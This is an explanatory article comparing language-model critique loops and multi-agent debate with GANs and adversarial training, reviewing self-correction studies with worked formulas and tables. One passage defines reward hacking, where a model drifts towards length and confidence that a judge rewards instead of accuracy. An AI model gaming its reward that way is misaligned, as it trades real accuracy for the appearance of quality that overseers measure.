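# Iterative critique between paired language models, compared with adversarial training

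## How a critique loop works and how a GAN works

In iterative critique, one language model writes an answer, a second points out its flaws, and the first revises it. The exchange can stop after one round or continue for many. Because one network produces something and another judges it, people often compare this to a generative adversarial network (GAN), a 2014 design in which two neural networks train against each other. The comparison fits some systems much better than others, because some only pass text between two copies of a trained model, while others train both models in response to each other.

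The generator is the model that writes the answer and usually revises it; papers also call it the actor, reasoner, student or policy. The critic is the model that judges an answer and describes its faults in words. It has little in common with the "critic" in reinforcement learning, which is a function that estimates future reward.

### Changing the prompt and changing the weights

A language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, a program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the network again on the longer text, and repeats until it draws an end marker. This process samples an answer y to a prompt x with probability p_θ(y | x), which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The symbol θ stands for the model's weights, the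 numbers that are set during training and stay fixed in ordinary use.

Besides sampling again, there are two ways to get a different answer from such a model. A user can change the text in x, which has an effect only while that text stays in the prompt. Or a developer can train the model further, which changes θ and, from then on, the distribution of answers to every prompt.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that improve models through feedback in words, sorts the field largely by whether the feedback changes the model's weights. Its working example is a program that repairs software. The program writes a patch, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, all with fixed weights. Later, its developers fine-tune the model on the successful and failed attempts. The same error message thus serves first as temporary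 text in a prompt and later as training data. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes "inference refinement", which improves an output without changing the parameters, from "model optimization", which changes them.

### The critique loop

Written as an algorithm, a critique loop for a task x has four steps.

1. Draw a first draft y₀ from the generator, given x.
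2. Draw a critique cₜ from the critic, given x and the current draft yₜ.
3. If the stopping rule applies, return yₜ.
4. Otherwise draw a revision yₜ₊₁ from the generator, given x, yₜ and cₜ, and go back to step 2.

According to Tayal and colleagues, *SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) formalised this pattern. A single model drafts, gives feedback and revises, using a separate prompt with a few worked examples for each task and no additional training. In one example, the draft is a function that adds up the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. The feedback is that the loop is slow and that the formula n(n+1)/2 could be used instead, and the revision replaces the loop with one line. Madaan and colleagues ask for critiques like this one, which identify a specific part of the draft and a specific change to make.

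In their procedure, the revision prompt contains the whole history of drafts and critiques (y₀, c₀, y₁, c₁ and so on), so earlier mistakes remain in view. The loop stops either after a fixed number of rounds (they allowed at most four) or when the model writes a stop signal into its feedback. Under the second rule, if the critic finds no fault in the first draft, the loop ends and the draft goes out unchanged, even if it is wrong.

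Using two different models instead of one changes little in the algorithm except that steps 2 and 4 use different weights, which may help if the second model has different weaknesses from the first. Either way, the critique is sampled from a language model, so a second run on the same draft may produce a different complaint, or none. The critique depends only on x, yₜ, the critic's weights and random sampling, so no new information about the task enters the loop unless somebody gives the critic a tool, a document or a known answer. Without these, any gain must come from the models being better at finding and repairing faults than at avoiding them in a first draft. That may be true for some tasks, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee it, and Tayal and colleagues report that self-correction gets worse where the critic shares the generator's blind spots.

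### The generative adversarial network

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, had a different problem in mind. They had a collection of examples, such as photographs of faces or handwritten digits, and they wanted a network that would produce new examples of the same kind. Their proposal was to train two networks together. The generator G takes a vector of random numbers z and turns it into a sample G(z). The second network, the discriminator D, takes a sample x (the letter no longer means a prompt) and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x came from the real data and not from G. Both networks work on the same quantity, the value function:

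V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real examples, and the second is over random inputs z. The discriminator is trained to raise V by giving high scores to real samples and low scores to generated ones. The generator is trained to lower V, which it can do only by producing samples that the discriminator scores highly. This is a zero-sum game because one network's gain is the other's loss. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police.

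Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator. The program draws a batch of real examples and a batch of generated ones and adjusts the discriminator's weights slightly in the direction that raises V. Then it draws fresh random inputs and adjusts the generator's weights slightly in the direction that lowers V, using the gradient that flows back through the discriminator. Goodfellow and colleagues took one discriminator step for each generator step in their experiments. Early in training, the discriminator confidently rejects nearly every generated example, so log(1 − D(G(z))) is nearly flat and gives the generator almost no gradient. To avoid this, they suggest training the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead. The two objectives are still opposed after this change, but they no longer sum to zero.

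What the game leads to, in theory, follows in two steps. Write p_data for the distribution of the real data and p_g for that of the generator's samples. For a fixed generator, the discriminator has to choose, at every x, the score D that makes p_data(x) log D + p_g(x) log(1 − D) as large as possible. Elementary calculus gives the answer:

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

Substituting this score into V gives an expression that depends only on the generator, which Goodfellow and colleagues show equals −log 4 + 2·JSD(p_data, p_g). JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions. To compute it, one averages the two distributions, measures how far each lies from the average (by the mean of the logarithm of the ratio of probabilities), and takes the mean of the two results. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.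 Against a perfect discriminator, the generator can therefore lower V only by bringing its distribution closer to the data distribution, as measured by JSD. The lowest value it can reach is −log 4 (about −1.386 in natural logarithms), and it does so only when it reproduces the data distribution. The discriminator then returns ½ for every input.

For example, suppose the data are tosses of a fair coin and the generator produces heads nine times out of ten.

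| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the data | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability under the generator | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Optimal discriminator score | 0.357 | 0.833 |

Suppose the real data are flips of a fair coin and the generator produces heads with probability 0.9. The optimal discriminator gives heads a score of 0.5/1.4, or 0.357, and tails a score of 0.5/0.6, or 0.833. The value of the game is then 0.5·ln 0.357 + 0.5·ln 0.833 + 0.9·ln 0.643 + 0.1·ln 0.167, or −1.183. This is 0.203 above the minimum of −1.386 and corresponds to a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.102. Because tails get the higher score, the generator's next update moves probability towards tails. With the discriminator again at its optimum, the value falls to −1.344 when the generator produces 0.7 heads and 0.3 tails, and reaches the minimum at an even split.

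Heads scores 0.357 in this example because it is more common among the generated tosses than among the real ones, not because heads is a mistake. If the generator had produced heads one time in ten, heads would have scored 0.833. A discriminator's score for a sample therefore depends on how often the generator produces it, whereas a useful critic should give the same answer the same verdict regardless of who wrote it. The standard also differs, because a GAN rewards likeness to the reference data. If one sum in five in that data is wrong, a perfect generator will also get one in five wrong.

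### Why the game may not settle

The argument for convergence in *Generative Adversarial Nets* assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and that training can adjust the distribution p_g directly. Real training adjusts a network's weights instead, and Goodfellow and colleagues concede that the guarantee then no longer holds. Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) calls non-convergence the largest problem facing GANs. Ordinary training reduces a single loss, but in a GAN a step that reduces one network's loss can increase the other's, so the two can keep undoing each other's progress.

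In the tutorial's simplest illustration, one player controls a number x and tries to lower the product xy, while the other controls y and tries to raise it. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. If both follow their gradients in infinitely small steps, x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x, so x² + y² stays constant and the pair circles the equilibrium forever at its starting distance. With finite steps, the pair spirals outwards.

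Something similar can happen to the coin. If the discriminator stays fixed at its scores of 0.357 and 0.833 while the generator adapts fully, the generator's best reply is to produce only tails. Once the discriminator catches up, the value is −0.955, worse than at the start, and heads now score 1, so the generator's best reply is to produce only heads. This failure, in which the generator covers only a few of the kinds of sample in the data, is called mode collapse. According to the tutorial, total collapse is rare in practice but partial collapse is common. For example, a set of generated pictures may all show the same dog from different sides. The tutorial attributes this to the order of moves. A generator does best by matching the whole distribution if the discriminator will respond to its changes, but by producing only the best-scoring point if the discriminator stays as it is. Alternating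 updates often behave like the second case.

Partial remedies exist. The tutorial describes discriminators that compare whole batches of samples, so they can detect fakes by their lack of variety, and generators whose training accounts for the discriminator's next several updates. In *Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Durr, Mroueh and colleagues (2022) studied a simplified model that represents the generator as a set of interacting particles. They found that gradient penalties work best at intermediate strength, where they damp the oscillation just enough for it to die out.

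A critique loop between fixed models cannot fail in this way. It may circle within one conversation, with a revision restoring what an earlier critique removed, but the next task starts from the same weights. The problem can arise once training updates the generator and critic in alternation, so that each adapts to the other (co-training).

### Learning from a reward

Most of the language-model systems that do change weights use reinforcement learning. The model draws an answer y to a prompt x without being shown a correct one, the answer is given a number R, called the reward, and training changes the weights to raise the average reward. In the simplest method, REINFORCE, each answer shifts the weights in the direction that makes that answer more probable, by an amount proportional to its reward, usually after subtracting the average reward of comparable answers. With that subtraction, answers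 that score above average become more likely and those that score below it become less likely. The reward may come from a program that checks the result, from a person, or from another model, and training raises the reward whether or not it measures accuracy. If a judge gives high marks to long or confident answers, the model will drift towards length and confidence without becoming more accurate, which researchers call reward hacking. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* describes the GAN generator as learning by "a strange kind of reinforcement learning", with the discriminator's score as its reward. It is strange because the reward keeps changing as the discriminator learns, and because the generator gets the reward's gradient as well as its value. That gradient is lost when the output consists of separate words, and the tutorial lists REINFORCE as one way around this.

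### Two meanings of "adversarial training"

The phrase "adversarial training" adds to the confusion because it has two established uses. It can mean training a GAN. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* mentions a workshop on adversarial training at the same conference, where the invited talk was titled "How to train a GAN", and Durr and colleagues also use the phrase this way. It can also mean training a model on inputs chosen to make it fail.

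This second use grew out of the discovery that image classifiers can misread a picture after a change too small for a person to notice. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a quick way to produce such changes. The method computes how the classifier's error depends on each pixel, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the error. A network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of pictures altered this way. Training the same kind of network on a mixture of clean and altered pictures, with new alterations computed against its current weights throughout training, reduced the figure to 17.9%. Training on pictures with random noise of the same size left it at 86% to 90%, so the benefit came from choosing the alterations that raise the error most.

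Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the idea into a general form:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct label, L the model's error and S the set of permitted alterations δ. The inner part searches for the alteration that makes the error largest, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The search takes repeated small steps that increase the error, returning to the permitted set whenever a step leaves it. Under the strongest attacks tried, the best networks trained this way correctly classified more than 89% of digits and 46% of the images in CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs.

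The formula for training a classifier on altered pictures has a minimum and a maximum, like that of a GAN, but the two methods have little else in common. The adversary is a search procedure with no weights of its own, and training produces a more robust classifier rather than a generator of new samples. The conference version of *Generative Adversarial Nets* already warns against confusing the two. The source of truth also differs, because each altered picture keeps the label of the original, on the assumption that such a small change cannot turn a 3 into a 7.

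*PRM-Free Security Alignment of Large Models via Red Teaming and Adversarial Training* (2025) describes the second use, for language models, as exposure to hostile inputs during training so that similar attacks fail later. The two uses can overlap. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes Adv-RM, a method that targets a reward model, which scores answers for use in reinforcement learning. Adv-RM trains a second model to write poor answers that get high scores, then trains the reward model on them. The purpose is robustness, but the adversary is a network that learns. A critique loop between fixed models is not adversarial training in either sense, because it trains no models.

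### Four questions to ask of any pair

The words "generator" and "critic" settle very little about how a given system works. Four questions settle more.

1. Does the procedure update any weights, and if so, whose?
2. Do the two models have opposed objectives?
3. What does training reward the critic for?
4. What ties the critic's verdict to the truth?

Training a GAN updates both networks, which have opposed objectives, and rewards the discriminator for telling real samples from generated ones. In a critique loop like that of Madaan and colleagues, no weights change. Neither the writer nor the critic has a mathematical objective, so there are no objectives to oppose each other. A prompt may ask for a harsh critic, but the model incurs no loss if the next draft is good. The critic also receives no reward within the loop, although whatever earlier training made the model helpful or agreeable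 will affect its critiques.

The two methods differ most on the fourth question. The generator in a GAN never receives the real data and learns about them only through the discriminator. This works because the discriminator trains on real examples at every step. In a critique loop, a grounding signal plays the role of the real data. This signal is information about correctness from outside the models, such as a test result, a retrieved document, a known answer or a human label. Some critics have one, but a critic that works from a prompt alone may have only the task and the answer.

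## Self-critique with no outside check

Researchers use the term "intrinsic self-correction" for revision without an outside check. Most tests of it use one model as both generator and critic, as *SELF-REFINE* did in 2023.

### Better style, same mathematics

Madaan and colleagues tried their loop with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks: replying in dialogue, reversing the sentiment of a text, inventing acronyms, speeding up code, making code more readable, writing a text that uses 20 to 30 given words, and solving grade-school math problems. Automatic measures scored the math answers, the speed of the code and the use of the given words. For most of the other tasks, people chose between outputs without knowing which was the revision, or GPT-4 made the choice.

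The gains were large where quality was a matter of preference. With GPT-4 as the generator, the preference score in dialogue was 74.6% for the revised reply and 25.4% for the first draft. Coverage of the given words rose from 15% to 45%, and the share of programs made faster rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. Scores in mathematics barely changed, with GPT-4 going from 92.9% to 93.1%, ChatGPT from 74.8% to 75.0%, and GPT-3.5 staying at 64.1%. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to a failure to find errors, since 94% of ChatGPT's feedback on mathematics was that everything looked good. The gain exceeded five points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

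Some of the other gains may have come from a weak first prompt. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, noticed that in the word-list task, only the feedback step clearly told the model to use all the words. When they added that instruction to the first prompt, ChatGPT's first draft covered 81.8% of the words, more than the 67.0% that Madaan and colleagues had reported after revision. Running the critique loop on these drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%.

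### What happens when the oracle goes

Huang and colleagues then tested self-correction on reasoning, where earlier papers had reported clear gains. They prompted each model three times, first for an answer, then for a review of it, and then for a new answer. The tests included GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school math problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge with five options per question. GPT-3.5 answered every question, and GPT-4 answered a random 200 from each set.

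The earlier papers had used an oracle, a checker that is always accurate about whether an answer is right. It gave no hints, but it stopped the loop as soon as the answer was correct. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds with the oracle and then repeated the experiment without it.

| Accuracy (%) | First answer | With oracle | No oracle, round 1 | No oracle, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
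| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |

Every test that showed a gain with the oracle showed a loss without it. GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA may have fallen sharply because the wrong options are often loosely relevant to the question, and a request to look for problems can push the model towards one of them. In a mathematics example, GPT-3.5 correctly worked out that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. When told to find problems with its answer, it reported a mistake in the calculation.

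More neutral wording helped a little. When asked only to verify its answer, GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K, a drop of one question in 200. With the same wording, Llama-2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 58.0% after one round and to 41.5% after two.

The gains with the oracle are also less impressive than they look. In the first version of their paper, Huang and colleagues kept the oracle but replaced the model's revisions on CommonSenseQA with random guesses among the options not yet tried. GPT-3.5 starts with 75.8% of the questions right. Each question it got wrong has four options left, so the first guess corrects a quarter of the errors and the second corrects a third of the rest. This raises accuracy to 81.9% and then 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached by reviewing its answers. After four rounds, guessing always reaches 100%. For GPT-4, guessing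 gives 91.0% after two rounds, compared with 85.5% for self-correction. The comparison doesn't carry over directly to GSM8K, which has no short list of options to guess from, but there too the oracle prevents changes to correct answers while the model gets more attempts at the wrong ones.

### Counting repairs and damage

A little algebra explains both halves of the table. Let p be the share of answers that are right before a round, r the share of wrong answers that the round repairs, and h the share of right answers that it damages. Accuracy after the round is

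p′ = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)r

The change is (1 − p)r − ph, so a round helps only if

r/h > p/(1 − p)

With an oracle, the damage rate h is zero, so any repair raises accuracy. Without one, the required ratio of repair rate to damage rate is p/(1 − p), which rises steeply as the model's starting accuracy p approaches 100%. GPT-4 started at 95.5% on GSM8K, so its repair rate had to be about 21 times its damage rate (0.955/0.045). In a sample of 200, it had only nine wrong answers to fix and could lose any of 191 right ones. For GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, the required ratio was only about 3, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1%, so the model abandoned at least about half of its right answers.

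Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, extend the calculation to many rounds. If r and h stay constant, accuracy after t rounds is

pₜ = c − (1 − r − h)ᵗ(c − p₀), where c = r/(r + h)

Accuracy approaches c from any starting point, so a model that starts below c improves and one that starts above it gets worse. With an oracle, c is 100%. Yang and colleagues measured the rates in a single round, and the curve predicted from them closely matched the results of five actual rounds across eight models (including Llama-3-8B and GPT-4 Turbo) and eight datasets.

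The formula, applied to GPT-4's three scores on GSM8K, gives a repair rate of about 32%, a damage rate of about 6% and a limit of about 85%. These values are rough because they rest on net losses of eight questions and then five. Still, they show how much the result depends on starting accuracy, since the same two rates would raise a model from 60% to about 69% in one round.

Stronger models don't necessarily repair a larger share of their errors. According to *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy repaired 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 repaired 26.8% and a Claude model 29.1%. The errors that a strong model still makes may be harder to fix. At 94% accuracy, a repair rate of 16.7% improves accuracy only if the model changes fewer than about 1.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones. In the same experiments, detecting more errors didn't always mean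 repairing more. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors and the Claude model only 10.1%, yet the Claude model repaired a larger share. Some of its repairs presumably came from answering again rather than from spotting the mistake.

### Newer models, mixed results

Three studies from 2026 give enough detail to apply this accounting to later models. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues) tested Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and a Gemini Pro model (3 Pro Preview or 2.5 Pro, depending on the test). *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang) tested 29 open-weight models on GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (causal inference). *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues) ran one round of Self-Refine on models including GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The table converts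 some of their counts into rates.

| Study, model and test | Start (%) | Repair rate (%) | Damage rate (%) | r/h | Needed | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang: Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 35.0 | 19.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 43.0 |
| Zhang: Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3 | 35.0 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 8.4 | 88.2 |
| Zhang: Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5 | 27.3 | 2.5 | 10.7 | 12.3 | 92.2 |
| Stav and colleagues: Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0 | 12.4 | 77.3 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 13.5 |
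| Stav and colleagues: Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0 | 25.0 | 3.5 | 7.2 | 5.3 | 85.1 |
| Wan and colleagues: DeepSeek-R1, Game of 24 | 84.7 | 33.3 | 44.6 | 0.7 | 5.5 | 52.0 |

The two Llama models repaired the same share of their errors, yet one gained 25 points and the other lost one point. The gain is less encouraging than it seems because Llama-3.1-8B started at 17.4% on problems for schoolchildren, which suggests that the first prompt produced poor answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost three quarters of its correct answers on Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, but its score still rose slightly because it had so few to lose. The rise was not statistically significant.

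The most convincing improvements come from tasks where an answer can be checked against the question itself. In SAT, the model must find true-or-false values for variables that make a logical formula true. Such values can be very hard to find, but they can be checked by substitution alone. All five models that Stav and colleagues tested improved on SAT. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% without turning any correct answer into a wrong one, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview rose from 97% to 100%. Across the subtasks of BBEH, a set of hard reasoning problems, the average gain tended to be larger where answers were easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65), although language models rated how verifiable each subtask was.

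Game of 24 complicates this explanation. The player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Answers are also easy to check, but DeepSeek-R1 still changed 45% of its correct answers to wrong ones. A check helps only if the critic carries it out properly, and the prompt probably matters too. Zhang compared five revision instructions on BoolQ with 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one by the least, and the ones that pushed hardest for a change added more errors than corrections. In Codenames, a word-association game, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell.

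In Zhang's study, always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test. This result is much less uniform than the one from 2023, but it gives no reason to revise by default.

### Deciding when to revise

If revision corrects some answers and spoils others, it makes sense to use it selectively. Zhang trained gates, small classifiers that use features of the first answer, such as its confidence scores and format, to decide whether to run a revision. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while using the gate raised it to 86.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the gate scored only 0.6 points higher than revising everything. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the gate left it at 56.1%.

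Zhang calls these results exploratory, because the surviving records are not enough to confirm that the gates' test examples were independent of their training. The gates also depend on an outside check before the loop runs, though not during it, because training them requires known answers to show which revisions helped.

Another way to limit the damage is to revise several solutions to the same problem and then take the most common final answer. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Refining Over Resampling*, with eight solutions per problem and four rounds of critique and correction for each. They used four small open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% with this method, compared with 29.4% when taking the most common of eight unrevised answers.

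The critique itself contributed little of this gain. When Bilal and colleagues left it out and just had the model correct its previous reasoning, accuracy was still 55.6%. The full method also makes 104 model calls per problem, three in each round, while the plain vote makes eight. This difference matters because Huang and colleagues had found that debate among copies of a model did worse than a plain vote over the same number of answers.

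### Does it help to hide who wrote the answer?

A critic might do better if the draft did not appear as its own work. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this with planted errors. In one condition, an error such as "1 + 1 = 3" stood in the model's own unfinished reply, and the model continued from there. In the other, the same error stood in the user's message. The blind spot is the proportional loss of accuracy between the two:

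blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its recovery rate when an error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that recovers in 60% of cases when the error is the user's and in 21.3% when it is its own has a blind spot of 64.5%, which was the average across 14 open models without special training in reasoning.

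The figure comes from planted errors, most of them in mathematics, so it does not measure the share of its own mistakes that a model overlooks. The two conditions differ in where the error sits in the conversation as well as in who seems to have written it. Neither includes an explicit request for criticism, whereas a critique loop always does. When models had made mistakes naturally and left them uncorrected, relabelling those mistakes as someone else's led to a correction in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases.

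Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In the ordinary instruction datasets he examined, the typical example contains no correction phrase such as "Wait" or "Hold on". Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training, and fine-tuning one model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced it by 76.0%.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested review in a fresh session that contains only the finished work. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work, a mix of code, documents and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of real errors that the review found.

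| Review by Claude Opus 4.6 | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, finished work only | 28.6 |
| Same session, one review | 27.1 |
| Fresh session, with the original instructions | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | 21.7 |

Review in a fresh session did clearly better than a second review in the old session, but not significantly better than a single review there (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper claimed an advantage over the single review, but Song withdrew the claim after excluding one run whose records he could not verify. With that run included, the difference would still count as significant. Either kind of review found only about 1.4 of the five errors on average. The experiment measured detection, not revision, and because the errors were planted, it doesn't show whether a fresh session helps a model find its own mistakes.

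### Reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, often checking and backtracking as they go. This removes much of the blind spot. Tsui found that it was small in these models and sometimes negative, meaning they recovered more often from an error in their own reply than from the same error in another source's text.

Recovery from planted errors is a poor guide to recovery from natural ones. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes into the working of Qwen3-4B and three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained on its output). On GSM8K, the DeepSeek models gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though the working still led to a wrong one. Without planted errors, a right answer followed wrong working in at most 1.9% of all questions.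 The model with the 1.9% figure recovered in about one in nine of the questions where its working had gone wrong. The measure leaves out mistakes that a model catches before it finishes its working, so it reflects the final step more than reasoning as a whole.

Reasoning models have had mixed results when they critique their answers in a separate step. Wan and colleagues report that one round of Self-Refine lowered average accuracy on five sets of puzzles and competition problems from 73% to 70% for o3-mini and from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1. Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong answers on GSM8K but changed 31 correct answers to wrong ones, though many of its reasoning chains hit a length limit. On Corr2Cause, it gained 7.3 points. Gemini 3 Pro Preview improved on every test that Stav and colleagues gave it, though by only one or two points on BBEH.

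Reasoning models show that self-correction does not always fail. But they start with fewer errors to repair, so turning even a small share of their correct answers into wrong ones can cancel the gain. The form of the second pass also matters. Wan and colleagues had the model write a structured description of the problem, with its variables and constraints, and then solve it again. This raised o3-mini's average from 73% to 78% and DeepSeek-R1's from 69% to 72%. The second pass again had no outside check, though Wan and colleagues were testing their own method and two of the five test sets were small.

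## Models that debate, compared with a simple vote

A critic that has attempted the problem independently can compare a draft with its own answer. Multi-agent debate builds on this idea. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), several models answered the same question separately. Each model then read the others' answers and reasoning and wrote a new answer. After one or more rounds, the most common answer became the final one. The models, called agents, are usually copies of one model whose answers differ only because sampling is random.

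Each agent both generates and critiques answers, though its instructions may not ask for criticism. The prompt in *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) shows an agent the other agents' answers alongside its own and tells it to use them as advice for revising its opinion. Although the method is called debate, the agents don't have opposing objectives. The procedure changes no weights and has no grounding signal, so the only new material an agent receives is answers sampled from the other agents.

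### The same number of answers, with and without debate

Du and colleagues reported that debate beat single-model methods on six tasks. But three agents that debate for two rounds write nine answers. A program could instead use majority voting, drawing nine independent answers and taking the most frequent one. Huang and colleagues, who had found little benefit in self-correction, compared debate with majority voting on the full GSM8K test, using GPT-3.5 and the original debate prompt. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

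| Answers generated | Majority vote (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5 | – |
| 6 | 85.3 | 83.2 (one round) |
| 9 | 88.2 | 83.0 (two rounds) |

The original paper compares debate with a vote of three answers, and debate looks slightly better. When both methods use nine answers, debate scores 5.2 points lower than the vote, a difference of about 69 questions.

Newer small models show a similar pattern. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three agents answering over three rounds scored 3.3 points higher than a single agent on GSM8K and 6.6 points higher on MMLU, a set of exam questions. They had no advantage over a vote of nine samples on either benchmark, and on CommonSenseQA the vote scored 2.3 points higher. Debate also processed 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because agents reread each other's answers in every round.

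### Five agents on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues made a broader comparison with five agents. Their seven benchmarks covered arithmetic, GSM8K, medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, everyday knowledge and judging which of two replies is more helpful or harmless. Debates lasted two, three or five rounds. In some debates, agents saw all the other agents' answers; in others, they saw only some of them, or a central agent merged the answers. The vote used only the agents' five first answers, while a two-round debate produces fifteen answers in total, including those five.

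For each model, the table gives the debate setting with the best overall average. The rows for the other five benchmarks are averages of the published scores.

| Accuracy (%) | One agent | Best debate setting | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all seven | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| – arithmetic | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 |
| – GSM8K | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 |
| – other five | 67.2 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
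| Llama-3.1-8B, all seven | 62.0 | 69.9 | 72.4 |
| – arithmetic | 73.2 | 85.0 | 89.0 |
| – GSM8K | 73.9 | 81.3 | 87.3 |
| – other five | 57.4 | 64.6 | 66.1 |

For Qwen, the vote's lead came entirely from arithmetic and GSM8K. On the other five benchmarks, debate was 1.2 points ahead, a small difference on tests of 126 to 300 questions. For Llama, the vote led in all three rows. With three GPT-4 agents on four benchmarks, the vote and the best debate differed by at most about a point. It seems fair to conclude that voting accounts for most of the gain, but not that it always beats debate.

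Longer debates tended to do worse. When every agent saw all the answers, Qwen's average fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) found a slight decline on StrategyQA, a test of multi-step reasoning, as the number of rounds before the vote rose from one to ten, while adding agents helped slightly. The paper also found that the rule for ending the debate can matter a great deal. On murder mysteries, voting rules averaged 54.8% and rules that required agreement averaged 28.4%, but on exam questions the agreement rules did a little better. Approval voting, which lets an agent support as many answers as it likes, failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases because agents often approved every answer.

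Whether debate or voting scores higher can depend on the method for extracting final answers from the agents' responses. When Choi and colleagues asked agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% on GSM8K and debate scored 88.7%. With the extraction method from the original debate paper, debate scored 75.3% and voting scored 67.0%. Some of the early gains from debate may therefore have come from answers that were easier to extract after a round of debate, rather than from better reasoning.

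### Why counting answers is neutral on average

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent has a positive weight α for each possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's weight divided by the sum of all the weights. To respond, the agent draws a set of answer probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these weights as its parameters, then draws an answer using those probabilities. On average, the probability that the agent gives an answer equals its belief in that answer.

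After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it, itself included. Let p be its belief in the right answer, A the sum of its weights, n the number of answers it sees, and c the number of those that are right. The new belief is

p′ = (pA + c) / (A + n)

If the agents it sees are right with average probability p, the expected value of c is np. The expected new belief is then (pA + np)/(A + n), which equals p. The belief is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value is always its present value. Belief in the right answer may rise or fall in a particular debate, but across many debates the changes average to zero.

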